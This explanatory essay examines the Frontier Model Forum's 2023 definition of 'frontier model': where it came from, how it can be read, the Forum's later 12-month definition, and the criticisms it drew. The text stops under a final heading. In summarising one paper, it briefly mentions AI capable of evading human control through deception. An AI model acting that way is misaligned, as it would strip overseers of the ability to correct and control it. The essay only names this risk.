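# The Frontier Model Forum's founding definition of "frontier model" (July 2023)

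## What did the four companies announce, and where did their definition come from?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July 2023. All four companies develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They founded the Forum to work together on the safety of the most powerful ones, which they called frontier models. They had to define the term to decide who could join, and the Forum's founding definition was a single sentence. Governments soon used similar wording.

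The companies published the same text on the same day. Anthropic (2023) issued it as a press release with contacts at all four, while OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) and Google's *Frontier Model Forum* present it as a joint announcement. The Forum had four aims: to advance research on AI safety, to identify good practice in developing and releasing models, to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Its most concrete early task was to build a public library of technical evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safe it is. The companies had yet to establish the Forum's advisory board, charter, executive board and funding arrangements.

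The definition appears under the heading "Membership criteria". It covers "large-scale machine-learning models" able to handle "a wide variety of tasks", provided that they "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The companies then list three conditions for joining. An organisation must "develop and deploy frontier models (as defined by the Forum)", show a strong commitment to the safety of those models by technical and institutional means, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, for instance by taking part in joint projects.

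The first condition excludes the most companies, since almost any serious developer could say it was committed to safety and willing to help. The words "develop and deploy" narrow the field further. Deploying a model means making it available for use, in a product or through an interface that other programmers can build on. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model but never deployed it would not qualify, nor would a firm that only sold products running on somebody else's model.

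### The sentence, phrase by phrase

*Large-scale machine-learning models.* In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a body of training data, so developers don't write out the rules themselves. "Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the quantity of data, or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One floating-point operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, includes a definition that covers every model within a factor of ten of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. It sets the threshold at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put GPT-4 at about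 2 × 10^25.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a later paper from the same institute, explains that lawmakers like such figures because developers can estimate them before training starts and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of compute above which a legal rule applies. The founding definition has no compute threshold, and no figure for parameters or data either.

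The phrase "exceed the capabilities" means that a frontier model has to be better than the best existing model, not just match it. But a model's ability varies from task to task. A new model may write better computer code than its rivals but translate worse, so whether it "exceeds" them depends on which tests someone chooses and how much weight each gets.

The companies did not say what date "currently present" refers to. It could be the day training begins, the day of release or the day a company applies to join the Forum. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so a model might meet the definition on one of these dates but not on another.

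The companies did not list which models they meant by "the most advanced existing models." "Existing" could mean every model that anyone has trained, including unreleased ones, or only those released to the public. An outsider could attempt to compare a new model with the released ones, but comparing it with every trained model would require access to competitors' unreleased work.

The phrase "a wide variety of tasks" limits the definition to general models. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks; researchers at Stanford popularised the term in 2021. Policy texts often use "general-purpose model" for much the same thing, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) treats the two terms as overlapping. It contrasts these models with a bank's model for predicting which loan applicants will default, which could not also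 serve as a chatbot. The founding definition excludes a narrow model like this, however good it is at its one task. The definition does not specify how many tasks make a "wide variety".

The definition contains no number, test or date for comparing models, and it does not specify who decides whether a model qualifies. The companies reserved the definition to the Forum, but on launch day the Forum had no executive board to apply it. The definition also does not mention danger, which is odd because the document's aims include minimising risks and its planned research covers ways to make models robust and detect anomalies in them. A model that outdid all others at summarising, translating and arithmetic would fit the definition even if it could not hurt anyone.

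### "Frontier AI" before the Forum

The companies cited no source for their wording, but the phrase "frontier AI" was older than the Forum. Brigitte Nerlich looked into its origins in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, prompted by a claim that OpenAI had coined it. In Nexis, a database of news articles, Nerlich found the first uses around 2018, several of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported the science minister, Wan Gang, as saying that China would train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO Magazine* described China as leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus, a database of scholarly articles, had only nine results for the phrase, the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine.

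Searches of two databases show that the phrase predates the 2023 debate, but they will not find the first person to use it, and Nerlich wrote that more research was needed. In these early examples, "frontier" is an ordinary adjective for cutting-edge work and implies no special danger. Nobody in them uses it to separate frontier models from other AI models.

That division appears in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test models for abilities that could cause harm on a huge scale, and they needed a term for the models where such abilities were most likely to appear first. They "loosely" defined frontier models as those that were close to, or above, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also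 differed from other models in their scale, design or resulting mix of abilities and behaviour. They included the first condition because a more capable model can do more kinds of harm, and the second because researchers understand a novel model less well. In a footnote, they conceded that measuring "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which evaluations to include and how to weight them.

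This definition is relative because it classes a model by comparing it with others at a given time. The founding definition has the same structure and some of the same vocabulary ("most capable existing models" in May, "most advanced existing models" in July). It is stricter, because a model close to the best no longer counts. It also drops the condition about novelty and the caveat about judgement calls, although applying it still required such judgements.

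*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published on 6 July 2023, twenty days before the launch, took a different approach. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, or evading human control through deception. This is a danger-based definition, meaning one that classes a model by whether it could have such capabilities. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its authors, so people from all four founding companies had worked on at least one of these two papers, although Anderljung and colleagues noted that authorship implied no endorsement by anyone's employer.

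The definition in "Frontier AI Regulation" covers models that "could" be dangerous, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. It leaves out narrow models, even deadly ones. When researchers turned a drug-discovery system to finding toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons, but the paper favors more targeted laws for such systems.

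They acknowledged a weakness in this approach. A regulator can't say whether the rules apply to a model until somebody has judged how likely it is to be dangerous, which may be hard. In Appendix A of the paper, which they revised in November 2023, they wrote that binding regulation "would require a much more precise definition". It should also be possible to apply that definition before a model exists, based on the data, algorithms and compute its developer plans to use.

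One option they considered was a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost close to $100 million or more. A threshold is simple and objective, and developers know in advance whether a project will exceed it. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute yields a more capable model each year, so increasingly powerful models could stay below a fixed threshold. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation.

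Anderljung and colleagues also considered an option close to the definition the Forum adopted. A regulator would identify the most capable models already shown to lack seriously dangerous capabilities, and regulate only models that exceed them. The threshold would change automatically as evidence about newer models came in. The comparison would serve a safety purpose that it lacks in the founding definition, because the reference models would have been checked for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that regulators could easily apply this approach, since a planned model might use more compute and data than another and still be less capable if the other had a better algorithm. They made no firm recommendation.

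They also disagreed among themselves about using danger as the criterion. Some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, perhaps identified by its use of more training compute than any system already deployed. Regulators would then not have to assess a model's dangers before deciding whether the rules covered it. Later that month, the four companies adopted a one-sentence definition much closer to this alternative than to the paper's main definition. The launch statement doesn't explain the choice, which may reflect a considered preference or just the convenience of a short phrase for a membership rule.

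On 17 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, listed "frontier model" among its more contested terms and wrote that there was "no agreed way of measuring" whether a model was one. It said training compute was sometimes used as a stand-in because it is measurable and roughly tracks the models people had in mind. It expected the label to shift to newer models as they arrived. That summer, two American research centres held workshops on how regulation should define frontier AI. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* records that staff from Microsoft and OpenAI took part as technical contributors.

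### The White House commitments of 21 July

The closest match to the founding definition comes from the eight voluntary commitments on AI safety that the White House announced on 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum was launched. Seven companies agreed to them. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include all four of the Forum's founders.

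The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lead almost directly to the Forum. In the second, the companies promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards on frontier AI safety. In the eighth, they promise to use frontier AI against society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, "early cancer detection and prevention" and cyber threats. The Forum's fourth aim repeats this list word for word, so whoever drafted the launch statement evidently consulted the commitments.

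A clause near the top of the document limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A model in scope would be more powerful than any yet released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, or OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for image generation.

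Both definitions depend on whether a model surpasses the best of its day, and neither includes danger as a criterion. The White House clause is easier to apply because it specifies released models, where the Forum has "existing" ones, and its named examples fix the comparison to the summer of 2023. But it gives no way to decide whether one model is more powerful overall than another.

The two texts also use "frontier" differently. In the White House clause, the frontier is the level reached by the best released models, and the commitments cover models beyond it. In the founding definition, the models beyond that level are themselves the frontier models. The seven companies were making promises about their next models, so it made sense to leave out current ones. The Forum, however, needed to choose members based on the models they were already developing and deploying, and it did not say in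 its launch statement whether any company could qualify under its definition.

### One model, two answers

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* sorts definitions of "frontier model" into three groups: those that set a compute threshold, those that compare a model's capabilities with those of rival models, and those concerned with unexpected and possibly dangerous capabilities. The founding definition falls in the second group and Anderljung and colleagues' definition in the third. The review also puts Shevlane and colleagues' definition in the third, presumably because of its condition about novelty, although most of its wording is comparative. The groups overlap somewhat, but the choice between a relative and a danger-based definition can decide whether a particular model counts as a frontier model.

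When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was more capable than the models already available and could handle many kinds of task. That made it a frontier model under a relative definition, but probably not under a danger-based one. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the foundation models then deployed "do not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" of the severity they had in mind, though they thought the next generation might. Because their definition includes models that "could" have such capabilities, a cautious regulator might have included GPT-4 at its release, before outsiders had tested it, and dropped it once the results were in.

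A model can also count as frontier under a danger-based definition but not under a relative one. This would happen if a later model proved able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a smaller company trained a model with the same ability a year afterwards, when the leading developers had moved well ahead. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this case. They wrote that once regulators know what dangerous systems look like, it will be possible to identify training runs that are likely to produce dangerous capabilities even without reaching state-of-the-art performance.

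## Can any existing model meet the definition?

Read literally, the founding definition excludes every existing model. It requires a frontier model to exceed the most advanced existing models, but any trained model is itself an existing model, and no model can be better than the best member of a group it belongs to. GPT-4, for example, was most likely the most advanced existing model in the summer of 2023, so it would have had to exceed itself to qualify.

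The founding definition describes an empty class, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't use the term "frontier model" to explain that term. A reader who had never seen the term could understand the definition. How much it matters that the class is empty depends on which models a candidate has to beat, and the wording allows at least four answers.

### Four ways to read "existing"

If a model has to exceed the capabilities of all existing models, nothing qualifies. An existing model would have to exceed its own capabilities, and a model that nobody has trained yet has no capabilities to compare.

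If a frontier model has to beat all *other* existing models, at most one model can qualify, and none can if two tie for the top. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In the scores that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the original GPT-4 has about 126, more than any other model released before the Forum's launch. Anthropic's Claude 2, released two weeks before the launch, has about 119. On this reading, OpenAI would have been the only founder with a frontier model, which would have left the Forum very small. Even OpenAI's lead is uncertain, since Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap.

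Another option is to compare a model with those that existed when its developer released it. GPT-4 passed that test in March 2023, and later releases by rivals could not change the result. But it is unclear when the status ends. If it never ends, every model that ever took the lead is still a frontier model, however weak it looks now. If it ends when another model takes the lead, it may not last long. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 on 16 April.

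Finally, "existing" could mean "released", so that frontier models are the ones not yet released. The White House commitments worked this way, but this reading fits badly with the founders' rule that members must "develop and deploy" frontier models. A model would stop being a frontier model once it was deployed, so no company could ever have one on the market.

"Develop and deploy" could be read charitably to mean that a company repeatedly trains models that outperform every available model and then releases them. Companies could satisfy the rule under this reading, but the Forum would still need to decide how recently they must have done so.

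### Better at what?

All of these readings also depend on which skills count. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch's index in 2026, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Neither was a frontier model if such a model must beat its rivals at everything, but both have a claim if a lead in one field is enough, and only GPT-6 Astra has one if the overall score decides.

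Two points is a small margin. Epoch has since changed its statistical method so that it can estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. The founders left it to whoever applied their definition to decide whether 72% is enough to "exceed" a rival.

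### The founders and their own test

The membership rule is circular in a second way, because members had a say in what counted as a frontier model, and a company needed a frontier model to be eligible for membership. To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", and on launch day the Forum was just the four companies, which had written the definition and were the only ones there to apply it. The statement that Anthropic and the other three published does not name any of their own models that met the definition.

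This isn't illogical, and industry bodies routinely write their own entry rules. But an applicant the founders rejected would have had no outside standard to appeal to, and the definition was worded so loosely that the applicant could hardly have used it to show they were wrong.

### What the founders probably meant

The companies almost certainly did not intend to write a definition that no existing model could meet. Elsewhere in the launch statement, they treat frontier models as already existing. They planned a library of benchmarks for them and invited "other organizations developing frontier AI models" to take part. In the same document, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, referred to companies "working on the most powerful models". The natural interpretation is that they meant the leading models of 2023 and whatever those companies built next. If so, the literal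 problem is only a drafting slip, which the wording of later policy texts, "match or exceed", would have avoided.

This reply is convincing about what the companies meant, but it gives up the one sharp boundary in the definition, which is whether a model beats the best existing one. With a "leading group", somebody has to decide how far behind the best a member can be. Claude 2 was seven points behind GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and Meta's Llama 2, released eight days before the Forum's launch, was about twelve behind. The founding text gives no basis for deciding whether the group includes both of them, only Claude 2, or neither.

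### The 12-month definition

The Forum later answered that question with a time limit. Its website now uses "frontier AI" broadly for the general-purpose models that "constitute the state of the art", a group it expects to change as the field advances. For membership, it uses a more exact definition: a frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The evidence can come from "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", which test for dangerous abilities. The Forum says it wanted a class wider than the current state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

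The Frontier Model Forum could have changed the definition at any time between its launch and September 2024. A copy of its site from 8 September 2024 has the 12-month definition, with the same explanation. A May 2024 copy of another page on the site doesn't narrow the range, because it has neither definition, though it still has text from the launch, including a plan to set up an advisory board "over the coming months".

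Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, within that period. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its announcement that members had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. This is looser than "develop and deploy", since a company can build toward a frontier model without having one. The announcement doesn't mention a new definition, so it doesn't show whether the Forum widened the class of frontier models to admit the two companies, or did so earlier or later.

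The looser condition did matter for a company in Meta's position. Epoch scores Llama 3 70B, Meta's best released model that May, at about 119, and GPT-4, then 14 months old, at 126. On those figures, Llama 3 70B would have failed even the 12-month definition, although the margins of error are wide. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July, would have passed with nearly 128.

The current rules keep some of this latitude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a firm to prove that it has the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. This wording replaces "and" with "or" and tests the company's ability, whether or not it has a qualifying model at the time. (The page's introduction still has "develop and deploy".) The Forum has made its safety conditions more specific. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish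 guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

However, the member firms still govern the Frontier Model Forum, which sets the criteria. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) restates the three criteria and then lists the board, which has one representative from each of the six member firms.

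### What the new wording repairs

The time lag matters most, because a new model no longer has to beat its contemporaries, only the best of what was already in wide use a year before. Models from several companies can therefore qualify at once, and a model doesn't lose its status as soon as a rival overtakes it. The comparison is also with models that outsiders can use and test, so nobody needs to know what competitors have in their laboratories. Mixed skills are less of a problem too, because a leading model will usually beat last year's best at most things, though the problem remains for models that are only about as good as last year's best.

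The Forum also specified the kind of evidence that counts, including, for the first time, evidence of dangerous capabilities. But because of the "or", a model can still qualify on ordinary benchmarks alone. The Forum didn't specify which benchmarks to use, how many make "a range", what to do when their results conflict, or who judges, though for membership the judge is presumably the Forum itself. "Widely deployed" is also vague. A developer may release a model to a few selected customers, then as a public preview, and only later as a finished product, and the 12 months could start at any of these points.

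A newer model is a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The word "other" means that the best of those older models also qualifies, because it doesn't have to outperform itself. The second-best doesn't qualify. If progress stopped, the leading model could keep its status indefinitely.

### A worked example from late 2026

Epoch's index can show how much the choice of definition matters, if it stands in for the Forum's unspecified "range" of benchmarks. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month and roughly matched Fable 5.2; Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes the two as the index's top models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026)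 reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Lee reports 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

Under the 12-month definition, a model on 5 December 2026 must outperform the best model that had been in wide use since at least 5 December 2025. In Epoch's table for 2025, that is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with a score of 154.

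| Model | Score on Epoch's index | Frontier model under the 12-month definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | close to 169 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | Yes, as the best of the older models |
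| Gemini 3 Flash | 153 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | No |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150 | No |

Ten of these thirteen models pass, and so would any others above 154. Under the founding definition the result depends on the reading:

- Compared with all existing models, none of the thirteen passes.
- Compared with all other models, none passes while Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level, and one would if either pulled ahead.
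- Compared with the models that existed at release, at least four pass if the status never ends: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each of which took first place on the index.
- If only unreleased models count, none passes, because all thirteen are already out.

At the bottom of the table, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 fail while Gemini 3 Pro passes, even though they are newer. Both still qualified on 17 November 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro was a day short of its anniversary and the best of the older models was GPT-5 Pro, with a score of 150. GPT-5 Pro qualified too. All three dropped out the next day, though nobody had released or retested anything. But if a preview doesn't count as wide deployment, they may not have dropped out, because Epoch tested the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

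These figures come from different dates, and Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so scores change slightly. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from Lee's figure of 166 to 169 by November. Shifts of that size would not affect the top nine models, which all score at least six points above Gemini 3 Pro, but they could easily change the order of the bottom four.

Epoch also cautions that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The second caution matters for the Forum's alternative route, high-risk capability assessments. A general-purpose model that trailed on the overall index might still beat every year-old model at, say, finding security flaws in software. The Forum's wording seems to cover such a model, but it is unclear whether success in one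 dangerous field is enough.

### A year behind the state of the art

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, uses a similar definition. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across many general benchmarks. Co-author Markus Anderljung also led the 2023 paper that defined frontier models by their possible dangers.

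Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles the Forum's 12-month definition. They say the main difference is that theirs also covers systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. The logic also differs slightly, because they require only that a model be close enough to the best, while the Forum requires it to outperform the models it is compared with. Two models that are each a year old and tied for the lead would both meet their definition, but neither would meet the Forum's, since neither outperforms the other. The same ten of the thirteen models above meet both definitions, with Gemini 3 Pro a borderline case.

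They chose a definition based on capabilities because capabilities relate more directly to risk than computing power or spending do. They acknowledge that the definition can miss a model that is dangerous in one area and mediocre elsewhere, because it uses general benchmarks, and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could catch such models. They also want any formal threshold of this kind to be easy to revise.

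A fixed time lag has another drawback, which the Forum's version shares. As Brundage and colleagues point out, it covers very few systems when progress is slow and many when it is fast. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason step by step before they answer. For models without that feature, the rate was 6 points a year. In December 2026, the previous year's best model was 20 points behind the leader, which is why so many models qualified. If it had been only 6 points behind, at 168, the newer models to pass would have been Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5.

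## What did critics object to?

Reporters covering the launch barely discussed the wording of the founding definition. They and the academics they interviewed mostly asked whether AI companies should be overseeing themselves at all. Later critics attacked the word "frontier", or the attention governments were giving the newest models. Only one common objection concerns how the definition works, namely that being ahead of its rivals is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be dangerous.

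### Companies setting the terms of their own oversight

On launch day, a headline in *Fortune* called the Forum "what may be the first true A.I. lobby". For the article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) interviewed Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan counts any attempt by an organisation to influence policy as lobbying, and assumes that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. But he did not want lawmakers to shut the companies out. He argued that only the people who built a model know exactly how they built it and what data they used, so regulators "will always be behind" and have to rely on them. He thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

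In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, an article for the website Futurism, Harrison Dupré had the opposite worry, welcoming the companies' cooperation but calling the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. Both worries could be justified, since a body too weak to bind its members can still influence laws. Harrison Dupré also came close to identifying the circularity in the membership rule, writing that newcomers had to be making "what the group deems to be" frontier models, but quoted the definition without asking whether any model could meet it.

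Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to self-regulation. "The regulation needs to come externally," Bender told the *Financial Times* that day, from a government that represents the people, as PYMNTS reports in *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. Bender would presumably have said the same whatever definition the companies had chosen.

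The technology industry's record made such critics more suspicious. In the *Washington Post* report *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, Zakrzewski and Tiku recalled earlier experiments in self-regulation such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. Consumer advocates had complained that such bodies distract policymakers from passing laws. Zakrzewski and Tiku also quoted Senator Josh Hawley, who said of the AI and social media companies, "We're talking about the same people." Hawley was commenting on the industry, not the Forum, at a hearing the day before the launch.

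In their report, Zakrzewski and Tiku noted that the Forum's focus on future models matched what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been telling audiences around the world. "We're not advocating for regulation of the current models," Altman said in Jordan that June, though he said a model with the power of all human civilisation would deserve some. A company that takes this view has an obvious reason to like a definition of "frontier" that begins just beyond its existing products. However, the founding definition regulated nobody, and the founders met their own membership rule only if their current models counted. The 12-month definition gives less cause for suspicion because it plainly covers models already on the market.

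The companies had tried to answer the charge of self-regulation in the launch statement. Anthropic and the other founders praised governments' existing work, promised to consult governments and civil society about the Forum's design, and offered to "support and feed into" international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. They did not, therefore, present the Forum as a substitute for government action. But feeding into government initiatives is lobbying in Fagan's broad sense, and the offer would hardly have reassured anyone who feared the companies' influence. By 2024, the Forum described itself as an "industry-supported non-profit" with mandates to identify good practice and support standards, advance research and share information. These mandates do not include campaigning on legislation, although a body that helps to write standards can influence policy without campaigning.

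Critics repeated the complaint in the autumn, when the UK government announced that its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, would focus on frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term. In the run-up to the summit, Stilgoe also warned about civil society's voice (PoliticsHome, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* also traced the term to an OpenAI white paper of 6 July and objected that the term was not neutral.

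The critics were wrong about the origin of the phrase. The white paper was Anderljung and colleagues' "Frontier AI Regulation", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, asked Stilgoe for a source and pointed out that only a few of its authors came from OpenAI. Making Science Public found the phrase in print by 2018. Stilgoe's main point still holds, because companies can set an agenda with a phrase they did not invent, and staff of all four founders had worked on the 2023 papers that gave the phrase its technical meaning. The UK government gave a better answer in *AI Safety Summit introduction*, where it explained that it had chosen which systems to discuss according to the risks they posed. That reason does not depend on what industry wanted, but it leaves open whose account of the risks ministers had accepted.

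Others objected to any industry involvement. According to The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued before the summit that technology companies should not help draft regulations because they tend to "underestimate or downplay" the range of harms and are less willing to support laws that threaten their profits. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. No rewording of the definition would satisfy these critics. Their argument applies to the 12-month definition in one respect, since the member firms still write the criteria for joining.

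### The word "frontier"

Some critics wanted to abandon the term. In *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" and argues that the terminology itself is harmful. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) object to the word's colonial associations.

Schneier and Sanders begin with the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who argued in 1893 that westward expansion was the key to American life. In Turner's account, the frontier let settlers rise by their own efforts. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick replied that white settlers had used the idea of the frontier to justify taking what they wanted from other people. Schneier and Sanders call this a "permission structure". People who think of a territory as new and open to claim feel free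 to ignore the rules that apply elsewhere. In the 1840s, for example, Californian gold miners trespassed on public land, and the authorities still let them claim the minerals and use the water.

Critics argue that AI companies treat data much as frontier miners treated water, training models on copyrighted work without a tested legal justification and hoping that the law can't keep up. They also object that the word "frontier" makes growth seem harmless when it harms other people. They cite the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, including descriptions of murder and child abuse.

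The historical parallel describes some companies' behavior well, but it is weaker as an argument about the word "frontier". Uber and Airbnb, which Schneier and Sanders also mention, exploited or ignored local laws without calling anything a frontier model. Schneier and Sanders could answer that the metaphor was already in use, since people had long called the internet an "electronic frontier". Still, the copyright dispute would be much the same if the industry had chosen a plainer name. Their essay does not discuss the Forum or its definition.

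The word also has friendlier associations, especially in Washington, where John F. Kennedy called a political programme the "New Frontier" and legislators more recently proposed an Endless Frontier Act. On Making Science Public, Brigitte Nerlich quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology". The dictionary's first example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. Nerlich compares "frontier" in AI to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because the word can suggest either innovation or mortal danger.

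In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Wakefield (2026) defends the romantic image of the frontier that Schneier and Sanders distrust. Wakefield sees a frontier as a place for experiment and thinks AI safety advocates have spoiled the idea by turning it into a barrier. Schneier and Sanders fear that the word encourages companies to break rules, while Wakefield fears that it now helps institutions impose them. A word that readers interpret so differently seems unlikely to have much effect on policy in either direction.

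A more practical drawback was that, after the launch, "frontier" was the industry's word, so people who used it risked sounding sympathetic to industry. The alternative "advanced AI" is plain and fairly neutral, but someone still has to decide what counts as advanced, and "highly capable foundation model" has the same problem. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, acknowledges Helfrich's criticism but keeps the term, defining it with the looser "match or exceed" wording. The Forum cannot meet this objection by redefining "frontier", because it would still be using the word, including in its own name.

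### Attention to present harms

Critics also objected that talk of frontier AI directs attention to speculative disasters and away from people whom AI already harms. Bender told the *Financial Times* that the fear that "machines will come alive and take over" distracted from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, said that many systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance had proved inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that might never exist drew attention from these problems. Stilgoe called the risks on the Bletchley summit's agenda "mostly imaginary" and arranged to discuss policing, workers' rights and the climate impact of AI at a fringe event the day before.

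The complaint also came from within the industry. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta joined the Forum six months later.

The founding definition mentions no risks, present or future, so it does not favour imaginary ones. But because it covers only general models, it leaves out most of the systems that worried Sharkey, such as software that ranks job applicants.

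The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, answers that different laws should deal with different harms. Laws on frontier AI cover catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. Other rules in Colorado, Illinois and California address discrimination and the misuse of data, and they apply to how people use a system, regardless of who built it or how capable it is. This division is sensible as long as legislators pass both kinds of law. Critics fear that legislators will put their effort into the first kind and neglect the second, but the critics' statements above include no measurements of how legislators divide their attention.

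In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar addresses the broader criticism that thinking about future AI feeds hype. He defends looking ahead, but only to possibilities that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and society now. That would rule out the more fanciful scenarios without limiting ethics to systems already in use.

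Critics have more reason to call the Forum narrow now than they did at its launch. In July 2023, the founders said the best practices they shared would address "a wide range of potential risks". A year later, the Forum's stated focus was significant risks to public safety and national security, which excludes most of Sharkey's and Bender's examples.

### Being ahead and being dangerous

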